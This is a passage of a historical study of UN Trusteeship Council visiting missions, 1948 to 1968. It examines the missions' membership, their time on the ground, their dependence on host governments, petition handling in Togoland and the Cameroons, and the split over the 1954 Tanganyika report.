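The Soviet Union's absence from the later missions probably had more to do with its opposition to mixed teams of administering and non-administering states, which any Soviet nominee would have had to join. In 1949 the Soviet representative told the Council that only non-administering states should take part, and he voted against Burns for that reason. In 1951 he did not object to the Dominican Republic and Thailand but opposed New Zealand and the United States, which were administering states. At his request the Council voted on the two pairs separately, and it approved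 New Zealand and the United States by 11 votes to 1, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eighth Session, 317th Meeting* (1951).

That cannot be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union never said in these debates that it would refuse a place. The other delegations may not have offered one. Sayre said in 1948 that he had approached every member of the Council and chosen those who could accept, but by 1951 Khalidy was proposing a list of countries and the other delegates were exchanging compliments. The administering states made up half the Council and could have blocked a Soviet candidate by voting together. They also had a motive, since few colonial governments in the 1950s would have welcomed a Soviet official asking villagers about their grievances.

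The Soviet Union's absence from the missions became harder to put down to chance as the Council shrank. By the mid-1960s the only non-administering members left were China, France, Liberia and the Soviet Union, and the four missions from 1964 to 1968 took their two non-administering members from the first three. France had given up its last trust territory only in 1960 and still governed colonies in the Pacific, so even the supposedly detached half of a team could include a colonial power. A Soviet member finally went to the Pacific Islands in 1973, alongside an Australian whose country still administered New Guinea. Either Moscow had relaxed its principle or the principle had never been the main obstacle.

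### Were former governors good inspectors?

The case for appointing people who had worked in colonial administration is that they knew what to look for. Australia nominated E. W. P. Chinnery for the 1948 mission because he was an anthropologist who had worked in the administration of New Guinea and had appeared before the League's Permanent Mandates Commission. Someone with that background could tell a real shortage of teachers from an excuse, and knew which files a district office ought to have. A host would also find it harder to dismiss criticism from a former governor than from a diplomat with no administrative experience.

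In 1948 Khalidy argued that states without trust territories should be in the majority on a mission, because its job was supervision and inquiry, and he suggested adding a fifth member. Australia's representative replied that the Council had settled on four because Tanganyika's administration would have trouble making arrangements for more. The team therefore stayed evenly divided partly for the convenience of the administration it was inspecting.

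In the same debate, the Philippine representative complained that the Western Samoa mission had already had a majority from administering states, since its members were an American, a Belgian and a Chilean. Sayre answered that the United States was not an administering authority at the time. That was true when the Council appointed him, but the United States took over the Pacific Islands as a trust territory that July, while the mission was at work.

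France's representative saw no need for a majority, because a mission did not vote and any member who disagreed could write a minority report. Two former colonial officials indeed could not outvote their colleagues. But a government can more easily ignore a divided report, so each pair had a reason to compromise with the other, and a report all four could sign was likely to be milder than two of them wanted. In 1954 the New Zealand chairman did dissent, over the date for Tanganyika.

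The Council was probably right to use people with colonial experience and wrong to give their governments half the places. It could have used such people as consultants, without votes, as it did with Keesing in 1947. The main safeguard was the presence of two members whose governments administered no trust territory, which did much more than the rule that everyone served as an individual.

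## Time, route and dependence on the host government

Members of a visiting mission could be independent of their own governments and still learn little if they saw only what a district officer had time to show them. Their access depended on how long they stayed, whether they could choose their route and change it on the way, and whether they had transport and translation that the host did not control. The missions usually had a few weeks in each territory and a real say in where they went. But they found it hard to change a programme once local officials had fixed it, and they relied on those officials for much of their lodging, food and transport.

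### Days on the ground

The Secretariat recorded how long each mission stayed in each territory, in annexes to the United Nations studies of Article 87. The counts below cover 1955 to 1968 and are listed with each territory's approximate area.

| Trust territory | Area, sq km | Days spent there, by year of mission |
|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | 940,000 | 40 (1957), 22 (1960) |
| French Cameroons | 432,000 | 32 (1955) |
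| New Guinea | 240,000 | 35 (1956), 36 (1962), 31 (1965), 43 (1968) |
| British Cameroons | 88,000 | 17 (1955) |
| French Togoland | 57,000 | 19 (1955) |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 54,000 | 22 (1957), 30 (1960) |
| British Togoland | 34,000 | 16 (1955) |
| Western Samoa | 2,900 | 13 (1956) |
| Pacific Islands | 1,800 (land only) | 28 (1956), 31 (1961), 31 (1964) |
| Nauru | 21 | 4 (1962), 5 (1965) |

The extreme case is the 1960 mission to Tanganyika, which spent 22 days in the territory, or 2 per cent of a three-year cycle. Tanganyika was nearly four times the size of the United Kingdom and had about nine million people, so the mission had one day for every 43,000 square kilometres and 400,000 inhabitants or so. Two years later, another mission had four days for Nauru, an island with a few thousand people and a coast road about 19 kilometres long.

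The visits were more useful than the 2 per cent figure suggests. Four people could find out that a school system had hardly any secondary schools without watching it for three years. But they had to travel widely, because they could learn little about a badly run district from a well-run one 500 kilometres away.

Bigger territories got longer visits, but not in proportion to their size. The French Cameroons was about 13 times the size of British Togoland but got only twice as many days. The main reason was that the length of the whole trip was limited, so a longer stay in one territory meant a shorter one somewhere else. Council members had other work, and Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium said in 1949 that many of them would find it hard to be away for 110 days.

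Travel also took up much of the total time. The 1956 Pacific mission spent 76 of its 105 days in the Pacific Islands, New Guinea and Western Samoa, which left 29 for Nauru and the journeys in between. The 1955 Togoland mission spent 35 of its 55 days in the two territories it inspected. New Guinea had its longest visit in 1968, the year Nauru became independent and the mission had no other territory to see.

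### Complaints about the first East African visit

The first regular mission to East Africa was in Tanganyika from 12 August to 21 September 1948, according to a parliamentary answer by the colonial secretary, Arthur Creech Jones (Hansard, 1949). Those 41 days were nearly twice what the 1960 mission had, but members of the Trusteeship Council still thought the visit to East Africa too short. Victor Hoo of the Secretariat passed on their view in July 1949, when the Council was planning its 1950 Pacific mission. The Philippine delegate, Mr Ingles, said the team had run out of time and left many petitions from Tanganyika without observations.

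The Secretariat responded by suggesting a longer trip and six members instead of four. The Council kept the team at four, by 8 votes to none with 4 abstentions. Ryckmans had pointed out that a team of four could split into two pairs, each with one member from an administering state and one from a non-administering state, whereas half of a team of six would always have more members from one side. His arithmetic was right, but six people could have visited more places.

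A short visit also made the findings easier to discount. In March 1949 the Council took up the report on Ruanda-Urundi, which Belgium governed. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Thirty-First Meeting* (1949), Ryckmans said that someone who spent about three weeks in a country could not know it as well as a permanent resident. He wanted the Council to withhold its conclusions until the Belgian authorities had replied. His point was fair, but it also suited Belgium, since any administering authority could say the same about almost any criticism.

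In January 1950 the UN Trusteeship Council lowered its expectations of visiting missions. The General Assembly had wanted them to report "fully" on progress towards self-government. On Ryckmans's proposal, the Council changed this to "as fully as possible", because the Pacific mission would not have time for a thorough inquiry. Awni Khalidy of Iraq objected to changing the Assembly's wording. Sir Alan Burns, who was about to lead the mission, answered that five months in the Pacific would not be enough for a full report on every territory. The Council kept the softer phrase in the terms of reference of later missions.

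### Resolution 434 (V)

In December 1950, after the first three-year round of visits, the General Assembly adopted resolution 434 (V) by 41 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The resolution recommended that the Council consider giving each mission fewer territories and enough time in each to do its work properly, making routes as flexible as possible, and lengthening visits without making them less frequent. It also made four lesser requests, about special problems, petitions, using sitting Council representatives as mission members, and explaining the trusteeship system to the inhabitants. The Council could fairly say it was already doing most of these.

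Members of the Council raised objections to the advice at their meeting of 1 February 1951, recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records, Eighth Session, 317th Meeting* (1951). Henri Laurentie of France, who had led the 1948 mission to East Africa, thought the request for longer stays slightly censured earlier missions, and called this regrettable. He also thought the request for fewer territories had no practical value. Francis Sayre of the United States worried about money, because fewer territories per mission meant more missions.

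Ryckmans thought the Assembly's requests contradicted one another. It wanted more missions and also wanted sitting members of the Council to staff them, but experience had shown that those members could not manage more than one mission a year. His better argument was that the right length for a visit depended on the task, and that a second mission needed less time than a first because it could concentrate on whatever had seemed unsatisfactory before. This works well for hospitals and roads but less well for politics, where the most important development may be a party that did not exist at the last visit.

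The Council referred the resolution to a committee of Burns, Khalidy, Laurentie and an Argentine representative, and gave them a week. The first three had all chaired missions, so they knew the difficulties at first hand but were also judging their own work. Even so, they accepted that missions had spent too little time in some territories. In June 1951 the Council resolved to be guided by the Assembly's principles and to take account of the committee's comments.

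The Council told the 1951 East African mission to spend enough time in each territory but did not say how long. That mission had to visit Somaliland as well as the two territories the 1948 mission had seen. At the next Assembly, critics pointed out that it had spent barely longer on three territories than the 1948 mission had on two. In resolution 553 (VI), the Assembly then repeated its request for longer stays. For 1952 the Council set a minimum of one month in the territories, and according to the United Nations study, that year's mission stayed in West Africa much longer than the previous one.

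The Council did less about the number of territories each mission covered. Its 1951 committee thought one team was enough for East Africa and one for West Africa, but recommended two for the Pacific. The Council sent only one team to the Pacific in 1953. A second committee had defended the long circuits in 1952, arguing that a mission judged better after comparing several territories. This argument has some merit, since a visitor who has just seen a reform working in a neighbouring territory is less likely to believe a government's claim that it is impossible. The Council did later give each mission fewer territories, dividing West Africa between missions in 1955 and the Pacific in 1961.

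Laurentie and Khalidy thought missions should be free to plan their own programmes, including their routes, but the Council made no new rule to protect that freedom. The 1952 committee argued that a visit's value did not necessarily depend on its length. It recommended planning visits carefully and splitting the team where this would help.

The campaign for longer visits had no lasting effect in Tanganyika. The 1957 mission stayed almost exactly as long as the 1948 mission, and the 1960 mission stayed little more than half as long. Visits to West Africa did get longer. The 1949 mission was in the British Cameroons from 1 to 11 November, by Creech Jones's account, and the 1955 mission spent 17 days there.

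### Who planned the route

The Council left the details of the route to the mission and the administering authority. In the 1949 debate, Australia's representative said a provisional schedule already existed for the 40 days the Secretariat had tentatively set aside for New Guinea. He suggested that a small committee of the Council prepare itineraries for all four Pacific territories. He also said Australia would welcome the mission for as long as it wished to stay, although his government's special representative had thought the New Guinea visit could be shorter.

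Mr Noriega of Mexico wanted the United States and Australia to propose the itineraries, and admitted that his own delegation did not know the area well enough to comment on them in detail. Ryckmans objected that nobody could plan a route without first knowing how much time there was. He said that with unlimited time he would probably give New Guinea a year.

Burns thought the mission should draw up its own itinerary in consultation with the administering authorities. The Council's President agreed, and said the Council had not told the previous mission where to go. This arrangement was reasonable, but Noriega's admission shows how much influence it could leave with the host. Officials knew which roads were open and where each chief lived, so a visitor who had never seen the territory could remove a stop from their draft much more easily than he could suggest a better one.

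Host governments also had a large say in the time of year when missions visited. In February 1951 Ryckmans suggested July to September for Ruanda-Urundi and Tanganyika, Burns preferred mid-September for Tanganyika, and the Council provisionally approved a sequence that suited both. Nobody seems to have found this suspicious, and there were ordinary reasons, such as rain and transport, to prefer certain months.

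The 1952 mission to West Africa had to study the demand to unite the Ewe people, whom the border between British and French Togoland divided. William Cargo, an adviser to the American delegation, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1952) that Burns thanked the United States for helping Britain and France with their wish that the mission arrive "as late as possible". The two governments had told the Council that they could not receive the mission before 1 September. Sayre had then proposed that it arrive by that date, investigate for 30 days, and have its report ready for a Council session starting no later than 7 November.

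On that timetable the mission would have had about five weeks to travel home and write a report on one of the most contested questions in the trusteeship system. Cargo recorded no explanation from Burns of why a late arrival mattered. The mission in fact left New York on 18 August. The UN's own study found that agreeing on dates had caused no difficulty in these years, but Cargo's memorandum is a reason to read that finding with some care, because the Council could reach a smooth agreement in public after the governments concerned had lined up support in private.

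### The working day in 1952

The same team, led by Roy Peachey of Australia, gave the best description of how a mission depended on its hosts. Its four members unanimously adopted a separate paper on working methods, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on Procedures of Visiting Missions* (1953). Local authorities had to find beds, meals and vehicles for the party, so they tended to set a programme for each place in advance, with school and hospital visits, interviews, receptions and dinners. Once hospital staff, teachers and chiefs had prepared for a particular hour, the mission could hardly skip the appointment.

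On a normal day the team set out early in the morning and reached the next town around noon or later, where officials and chiefs greeted it. It spent the rest of the afternoon touring the area, accepting written communications and holding hearings until dark. Then there was a reception, a dinner or both, which ended late. Most of the places where the team stayed had no electric light, so the members could not have read much at night even if they had been free.

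The members called this programme rigid and crowded, even though they had split into two groups on seven or eight occasions out of ten. Part of the pressure came from officials and inhabitants, who tended to expect a new mission to visit every place the last one had visited, as well as places it had missed.

The mission moved too quickly to deal with most written communications while it was still in the territory they came from. It received 425 in its first four days, in Lomé, the capital of French Togoland, and 3,439 from the two Togolands by the end. Secretariat staff tried to summarise and sort them, but the team had usually moved on before a summary was ready. Except for the more important papers on Ewe and Togoland unification, the members did not find time to meet about the Togoland communications until they reached Ngaoundéré, in the French Cameroons, more than 1,000 kilometres from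 Lomé. There they chose seven to send on as formal petitions, but they could no longer check any letter's claims on the spot.

### Lodging, escorts and interpreters

Host governments provided lodging and also local officials to accompany the missions. The United Nations study for 1955 and 1956 describes the officials' assistance as normal practice. In 1952 the officials included liaison officers, who tactfully cancelled engagements the mission could not keep. The mission praised them warmly.

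These liaison officers were probably as helpful as the mission said, but they worked for the government under inspection and knew the whole programme, including whom the inspectors were meeting and when. A villager with a grievance against the district office might reasonably have hesitated to raise it in front of one of them.

Translation is harder to document. The staff list in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on the Cameroons under French administration* includes one interpreter for a journey through four territories. The French Cameroons alone had well over a hundred languages. That interpreter could help with English and French, but for most conversations with villagers the team presumably used whoever was available locally, such as a clerk, a teacher or an educated relative. Hoo's 1949 discussion of language staff concerned the UN's official languages and the needs of the mission's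 own members. If a local clerk softened a complaint, the team probably would not have noticed.

Missions also depended on the administering authorities for transport. In July 1949, Hoo still did not know whether an administering authority would provide it for the 1950 Pacific mission. In West Africa in 1952, the local authorities had to arrange vehicles as well as rooms. The UN could in principle have hired its own vehicles where any were available, but it would have had to ask the General Assembly for more money.

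Officials also prepared written material. For the 1953 mission to the Pacific Islands, the American high commissioner's office produced a 40-page *Report, prepared by the High Commissioner for the United Nations Visiting Mission* (1953). Visitors with about three weeks for scattered islands reasonably needed a briefing, but preparing it let the administration choose which subjects to cover and which figures to put first.

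### Were the visits staged?

Hosts clearly influenced what the missions saw, but there is little evidence that they staged false scenes, for instance by filling a clinic with borrowed equipment or coaching villagers in what to say. The 1952 mission showed that its programme was crowded, and Cargo's memorandum is good evidence that two governments tried to delay its arrival, but neither source describes any deception during the visit itself.

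The mission attributed its crowded timetable to a natural desire to show it everything that would fit. That is plausible, because the inhabitants wanted visits too, and a district officer who had spent years building a school would want the UN to see it. But an official who wanted to keep inspectors from asking awkward questions might have drawn up much the same timetable. The members could not have told during the tour which motive was behind it, and in either case they lost the time they needed to think.

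The flood of letters is some evidence against large-scale staging. The 1952 mission received 4,235 communications across the four territories, so officials had plainly not sealed it off from the public. If they had faked whole villages, some of those correspondents would have had every reason to say so. (How freely people could speak to a mission in person is a separate matter.)

The lack of proven cases is limited evidence that deception was rare, because a mission that fell for a trick would not have known to report it. Members also relied on their hosts' hospitality for weeks, and the 1952 team thanked the governments and peoples for it in print. It would have been awkward to also report a mere suspicion, such as that a hospital had been repainted for the visit. Hosts probably often tidied up beforehand, as people do before most inspections, but rarely attempted elaborate deception.

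### Could the missions have managed alone?

But four people from New York could not have crossed these territories without official help. George Laking of New Zealand, who had been in Western Samoa during the 1947 visit, told the Council in 1949 how exhausting it had been, even though it covered only two main islands. He expected travel inside the Pacific territories to be far more tiring than travel between them, and he doubted that a team could cover the planned ground in about three months and still write a useful report. A mission that refused government cars and guest houses on principle would have seen less of the country, and probably less of its people.

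Visiting missions had to rely on the host government for cars and guest houses, but this did not justify letting it fill every hour of their schedule. The 1952 mission proposed that local authorities send their draft programme for each place some days ahead, so that a mission could decline engagements before anyone had prepared for them. It also wanted every itinerary to include free periods at regular intervals for reading communications and following them up. It suggested that local administrations announce, before a mission arrived, a date by which people should hand in their letters, as some had already done.

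A mission didn't need its own transport to change its route, because it could tell a government driver in the morning that it wanted to see a different village. Interpreters were harder to replace, because few people outside a territory spoke its languages, but a mission with some unscheduled time could at least have asked the same question again through somebody else.

The 1952 team also wanted future missions to avoid, as far as possible, retracing the routes of earlier ones. This would have saved days, and over several cycles the UN would have seen more of each territory. But it would have made it harder to follow up on earlier findings. If the 1949 mission found a hospital without a doctor, the surest way for the next mission to learn whether the government had sent one was to return to the hospital.

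## How missions heard from the inhabitants

A mission could see that a hospital had no doctor, but it needed witnesses to learn about a beating the month before or to find out whether people wanted independence. Its members could hold public meetings and private hearings, accept letters, and look into some complaints before they left. They learned a good deal this way, but the government under inspection could often find out who had spoken to them.

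### Hearings, rallies and letters

The 1952 mission to West Africa held hearings in every town it visited and in many villages along the road, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Visiting Mission to Trust Territories* (1952) on the demand to unite the two Togolands. The mission heard party leaders, elected representatives, chiefs and other individuals.

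In British Togoland the mission also attended four political rallies, but in French Togoland it attended none. The Comité de l'Unité togolaise, a party that wanted unification, had invited it to a rally in Lomé. Two members of a rival party, who represented the territory in the French parliament, warned that the rally could end in bloodshed. They said the administration had already asked both parties not to hold mass meetings. The mission kept to its hearings and told both parties that it might decide differently when it returned to Lomé, but nobody invited it then. This caution was probably defensible, but it let a party's opponents help decide how the mission met that party's supporters.

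A mission could either send a letter to the Secretary-General for circulation as a petition, which put it before the Council, or treat it as meant for the mission's own information. The 1952 mission treated 2,899 letters about unification in the second way, but sorted them and printed the totals. In French Togoland, 1,933 letters asked for immediate unification and independence, and 383 supported the party that wanted French administration to continue. The mission had no time to acknowledge each letter, so most of the writers could not have known whether anyone had read theirs.

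### Checking a complaint with the officials

The Council told the 1952 mission to investigate on the spot any petition that the mission thought warranted it, "after consultation with the local representatives" of the administering authority. There was good reason to consult them, since officials held the prison registers and court files, and a policeman accused of brutality was entitled to answer the accusation.

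When the mission consulted the administration about a complaint, officials learned of the complaint and often who had made it. The instruction did not require the mission to keep names from the officials it consulted. The mission's report named several people who had accused officials or chiefs of intimidation, and printed the denials underneath. Leaving out names would not always have protected complainants, because the details of a land dispute can identify the person complaining, just as the details of a safety complaint can identify an employee of an AI company.

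A case from Sokodé, in French Togoland, shows how hard it was to test a claim of intimidation. The president of the Comité's local section told the mission that its members had faced intimidation. When the mission asked for an example, he said that someone had threatened to leave the chief of Bafilo destitute if he supported the party. The chief then held a reception for the mission and said there that the French administration had never threatened him. That may have been true, but a chief who feared ruin would also have had reason to say it at a reception, and the mission recorded no private conversation with him.

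### Arrests around the 1952 visit

When the mission landed in Lomé on 21 August 1952, the Comité's supporters complained that police were keeping people away from it and beating some of them. They showed the mission 21 people whom they said the police had injured, some with limbs in casts. The French commissioner, who governed the territory, replied that only 13 people had reported to the hospital, eight of them with no sign of mistreatment. Two had fractures, one of which he attributed to a fall. He conceded that some policemen might have been less patient than they should with a small crowd near the governor's palace.

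The mission did get one practical result. After petitioners complained about police outside its offices, the administration agreed to withdraw the four policemen at the gates. Two others stayed at the crossroads to direct traffic. The withdrawal made it easier to approach the mission in Lomé, but it didn't protect people who then went home to villages with their own police.

The Comité also gave the mission a list of 35 supporters whom it said the authorities had arrested. The mission interviewed magistrates, consulted the prison register and obtained official information on 32 of the 35. Officials said five were unknown to the courts or had never been under arrest, but they confirmed 24 arrests between 11 August, ten days before the mission landed, and 29 August, four days after it left Lomé for the Gold Coast.

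| Accusation | Arrests | Dates in August 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading false information liable to disturb the peace | 7 | 11 to 23 |
| Forcibly resisting a representative of the local authority | 5 | 23 |
| Organising a collective refusal to pay tax | 12 | 26 to 29 |

None of the 24 was charged with speaking to the UN, and the tax cases may have had nothing to do with the visit. The accusation of "false information" is more worrying, because it could cover much of what an opposition party wanted to tell an inspector. An inspector could use a prison register to confirm that someone was in custody and on what charge, but not to find out why the police had chosen that week to act.

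The mission printed the allegations and the official replies without comment. This was fair to both sides, but it left Council members in New York to choose between two accounts, even though the mission had met the people who gave them. The mission could at least have said which account it found more believable.

### The 200,000 letters of 1955

The 1955 mission to the two Togolands received more than 200,000 communications, according to the United Nations. That was about one for every seven inhabitants, and about 70 times the number of letters about unification that the 1952 mission had received there. The mission spent 35 days in the two territories, and would have had to read more than 5,000 communications a day to finish them in that time.

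Most of the letters contained slogans or brief statements about unification and the future of British Togoland. The mission passed on fewer than 100 for circulation as petitions and kept the rest for its own information. The Council had sent the mission to find out what people wanted, and it did not need to examine the same slogan 50,000 times. The danger was that the letters not passed on might include somebody's complaint about a beating or a stolen farm.

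The number of letters was also an unreliable measure of opinion, because a party with more clerks and paper could produce more of them, whatever its support. In 1952, 38 people or groups, 31 of them in the Sokodé district, wrote to that year's mission to protest that signatures on the unification petitions from French Togoland were forged. A vote measured opinion better, and the UN supervised one in British Togoland in May 1956, when a majority chose union with the Gold Coast.

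Heise's *Securitising Decolonisation* recounts how the movement to unite the Ewe people and the Togolands used its right to petition so effectively that the issue dominated the trusteeship system for more than a decade, but the movement never achieved unification.

### A banned party as a witness

A second mission went to the British and French Cameroons between October and December 1955. The most important opposition movement there was the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), a nationalist party founded in 1948 and led by Ruben Um Nyobé. It wanted immediate independence and the reunification of the two Cameroons, and Um Nyobé had argued for both before a committee of the General Assembly in 1952.

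Serious violence broke out in the French Cameroons in May 1955. In July, France dissolved the UPC and its youth and women's organisations under a 1936 law against combat groups and private militias. The French representative, Mr Bargues, told the UN Trusteeship Council in March 1956 that armed groups had attacked public order and that the party had no deep roots in the population. The France Cameroon Commission, a group of historians who later examined France's conduct, found that the French authorities had used political, police and judicial repression against the UPC and intensified it after the ban.

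The mission declined papers sent through the dissolved organisations. It accepted other letters but had too many to read individually, though it took some account of them in its report. The declined papers went to UN headquarters, mostly in large packages, and about 35,000 communications in all were soon waiting there to be sorted.

The UN could still accept petitions from the party after the French ban. On 6 September 1955, almost eight weeks after the dissolution, it circulated one from a Douala committee of the Union des Populations du Cameroun (1955). By refusing the party's papers, the mission let the government it was inspecting decide which organisations could give evidence, though it may have found it awkward to accept them while it depended on French officials for its tour.

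In the UN Trusteeship Council's *693rd Meeting* (1956), the Italian delegate recalled that the mission had also said it hoped calm would return once the guilty parties had been punished. Because the mission had turned away papers from one side, it was poorly placed to judge who was guilty.

The Council gave the 35,000 communications to the representatives of Australia and India. They put the number at about 33,000 in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Final report of the Committee on Communications from the Cameroons* (1956), and picked out 629 with specific or personal complaints. The Council had 506 of these circulated as petitions and dismissed the rest as inconsequential. Of the 506, 364 were claims for lost property and 60 were mainly about relatives who the writers said were dead, injured, in prison or missing. The other 82 ranged from land disputes to the pay of village chiefs.

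These 506 complaints were the kind that a visitor could have checked. In the area around the town of Loum, 32 people listed what they had lost. Several blamed "the colonialists and their lackeys" in the same words, which suggests that somebody had helped them write. But the lists differed a good deal. A photographer listed his camera, and another man listed three machetes and a penknife. On one list somebody had changed the total by hand from 150,730 francs to 500,655, without explanation. An inspector in Loum could have looked for the remains of the houses and asked the neighbours, which the two diplomats sorting the complaints in New York could not do.

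Some of the writers described reprisals or pressure connected with the visit. One man said the police had arrested and were ill-treating a child who had handed petitions to the mission when it reached Yaoundé. A widow in Douala wrote that the French had prevented her from seeing the mission and had asked her three times to say that the UPC had killed her husband. Another widow there said the government was trying to bribe her to say the same thing. Two petitioners from Loum asked for a UN bodyguard.

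The committee summarised these accusations but did not investigate them. They came from one side of a violent conflict, and the same person may have helped both widows. The accusations are therefore weaker evidence than the 1952 arrests, which officials confirmed. But the UN could have asked about a child in police custody in Yaoundé much more easily while its four inspectors were in the territory than six months later.

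### What happened to the banned party's petitions

The Council's petitions committee normally answered a petition by drawing the petitioner's attention to what the government had said about it. In early 1956 the committee considered petitions from organisations that France had since dissolved, and some members argued that the Council could not communicate with bodies that had no legal standing. The committee voted 4 to 2 for Belgium's proposal to leave the petitioners out of the resolution and simply note the government's observations.

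Meanwhile, UN letters to the dissolved organisations were coming back undeliverable. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, India agreed, and the Secretary-General did so. The signatories might now get an answer, but receiving a UN letter about a banned party's petition was risky if the police were watching the post.

In 1957 the Council adopted a new procedure for large batches of petitions about the same incident. According to the United Nations, a committee would combine them in one document that included the petitioners' names and places of origin. The administering authority would receive this document and three full typed copies of each petition. It could use them to investigate the incident, but it could also use them to identify the people accusing it.

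Britain and France later refused to comment on petitions from the UPC or its members, and the Council left dozens of them unexamined. In 1959 it left another 59 unexamined. The Soviet representative said that more than 700 other petitions from the French Cameroons had not really been examined either, because France had not cooperated. France replied that it had looked into them and sent a special representative to answer questions. By then the UPC had been fighting an armed rebellion for more than two years, and French troops had killed Um Nyobé in September 1958.

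*Temporalities of independence and closure* (Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise, 2025) compares the violence in Cameroon with Togoland's relatively peaceful path to independence under the same system of supervision. Given that contrast, it would be too much to blame the war in Cameroon on the UN's handling of letters. One difference was that the main opposition in French Togoland remained legal, could keep speaking to missions and won the 1958 election. The Tanganyika African National Union, founded in 1954, was also legal when it gave evidence to that year's mission.

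### Chiefs and women

Even where no party was illegal, missions heard more from some people than from others. The 1952 mission met chiefs at most of its stops in Togoland. Chiefs knew their districts well, but they were not always free to criticise the government. The Syrian delegate pointed out to the Trusteeship Council in 1956 that chiefs in the French Cameroons collected taxes and acted as judges, and that the administration exercised its control through them. An association of chiefs wrote that a village chief's allowance was 8 per cent of the taxes paid within 90 days and 4 per cent of those paid in the next collection period.

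Ten village chiefs from the Eséka area asked for a referendum on independence, saying that the opinions chiefs and civil servants gave the UN were often not their own. They claimed that the authorities were threatening to dismiss one senior chief, Théodore Hiag, because he would not take part in "colonialist terror". Hiag also wrote to the mission. According to the committee's summary, he welcomed it and asked for more schools, roads and dispensaries, but did not mention a threat. Either the village chiefs were wrong or Hiag was careful about what he put on paper, and a private conversation with him might have settled which.

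Women spoke to missions even when all the members were men. In Lomé in 1952, the women's section of the Comité complained to one such mission about police beatings. About half of the 60 Cameroonian letters about dead, injured or missing people came from women, most of whom wrote about their husbands. One member of the UPC's women's organisation, who signed with a thumbprint, said that she was in hiding and had no news of her two young children. When France banned the UPC and its women's organisation, women lost one of their few ways to approach the UN as a group.

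A woman with a complaint about her husband, her chief or her employer might have found it harder to raise in front of men. This is presumably why petitioners from New Guinea asked for a woman member, a request the Council considered between 1967 and 1969. According to the United Nations, other petitions from New Guinea in those years complained about land, loans and unequal pay for men and women doing equal work.

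The Council took note of the petitions and referred the petitioners to its own discussion and the government's observations. The only mission to New Guinea in those years, in 1968, had four members, all men. Adding a woman would have been fairly simple, since missions often split into smaller groups and she could have held her own hearings. She would also have needed a female interpreter.

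## The 1954 Tanganyika report and the dispute over a date for self-government

TANU was less than six weeks old when the 1954 visiting mission reached Tanganyika and heard its views. Three of the mission's four members recommended that the territory become self-governing within 20 to 25 years. Britain had never given a date and called the proposal wholly unacceptable. The mission's chairman also opposed it, and the American member had to tell the Trusteeship Council that his government disagreed with him.

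Reid of New Zealand chaired the mission, and the other members were Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The mission was in Tanganyika from 15 August to 18 September 1954, according to the United Nations' *Examination of the Annual Report on the Administration of Tanganyika, Year 1953* (1955). All four members later represented their countries in the Council's debate on the report, so each could defend or attack it in person.

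### What the majority proposed

In January 1952 the General Assembly invited administering authorities to estimate how long their territories would need to reach self-government or independence. Britain gave no estimate for Tanganyika, so the mission's majority made one. The majority wanted Britain to look several steps ahead and say publicly where they were leading. In paragraph 431, the mission accepted that the timetable might need revision as circumstances changed. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, Jaipal drew attention to this paragraph on 25 February 1955 because Britain was treating the date as fixed.

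The constitutional changes that went with the date were modest. The government held a majority in Tanganyika's Legislative Council, and the governor also chose the "unofficial" members who sat opposite. According to Hansard (1955), Britain was about to give Europeans, Asians and Africans ten unofficial seats each, an arrangement known as parity. The territory had about 22,000 Europeans, 80,000 Asians and 8 million Africans, so there would be one unofficial member for every 2,200 Europeans and one for every 800,000 Africans.

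The majority wanted to keep parity for three years, the life of that Legislative Council, and then give Africans more unofficial seats than Europeans or Asians. The government would still have had enough seats to outvote the African members. The mission also wanted to introduce elections to the council in stages.

The table compares the main proposals with Britain's answers in Parliament, in its written observations and in the debate summarised in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in Tanganyika* (1955).

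| The majority's proposal | Britain's answer |
|---|---|
| Self-government within 20 to 25 years | Wholly unacceptable |
| More Africans than Europeans or Asians on the unofficial side after three years | Parity should last for a considerable time |
| Elections to the Legislative Council, in stages | Later, in areas where people wanted them and they were practical |
| More Africans trained for and appointed to the civil service | Close to existing plans, provided that standards did not fall |
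| No more land for settlers without proof that it served the territory | Little different from the policy Britain had stated in October 1954 |
| An end to corporal punishment | Fewer offences would carry it, and public opinion needed persuading |

Britain accepted more of the report than the tone of its response suggested. It had announced its revised land policy the month after the mission left, although that may have been a coincidence. The main disagreement was about political power and when Africans would get it.

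### Reid's dissent

Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Colonial Secretary, confirmed to Parliament on 9 March 1955 that Reid had dissented from all the major recommendations, according to Hansard (1955). The mission had also visited Ruanda-Urundi, where its majority gave Belgium similar advice. Reid also dissented there, saying that the mission did not have enough evidence for such recommendations. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium told the Council that no previous chairman had refused to join in his colleagues' main conclusions.

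On 8 March, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, Reid said he wanted self-government for Tanganyika within the shortest possible period, but could not see how anyone could calculate a timetable that would be "anything but a fraud on the indigenous inhabitants". He argued that without economic independence, political independence would exist only on paper. He said nobody in the territory had seriously considered a date until outsiders raised the question. He preferred to build up local councils and delay elections until the whole population understood and accepted them.

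Reid was right that the date was hard to calculate. Jaipal's defence of it depended on rough guesses, such as the guess that Tanganyika could train enough local people in 20 to 25 years to replace most of its 2,800 European officials. Reid's claim that nobody had asked for a date was less persuasive, because Tanganyika had no elected legislature in which anyone could have asked, and its main nationalist party had only just begun.

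He also agreed with the mission on more of the smaller questions than Lennox-Boyd's answer implied. He supported its call for regular expert reviews of the East Africa High Commission, which ran railways, postal services and tax collection jointly for Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda. He agreed that African farmers needed easier loans, that schools needed more women teachers and that corporal punishment should end.

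Reid and Ryckmans also questioned whether the majority had the right to make such recommendations. Reid said the majority had usurped the Council's functions. Ryckmans said a mission's job was to help the Council interpret the annual reports, study any special questions it was given and investigate petitions on the spot. In his view, a mission that told an administering authority what policy to follow prejudged the Council's conclusions.

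Their argument was hard to reconcile with practice, because missions had been making recommendations since 1947 and the Council remained free to reject them. Lennox-Boyd's position was more defensible. He told Parliament that the UN could inquire into the administration of Tanganyika and that Britain had a duty to give it every facility, but that Britain alone would decide which recommendations to carry out.

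### Britain's objections and Jaipal's answers

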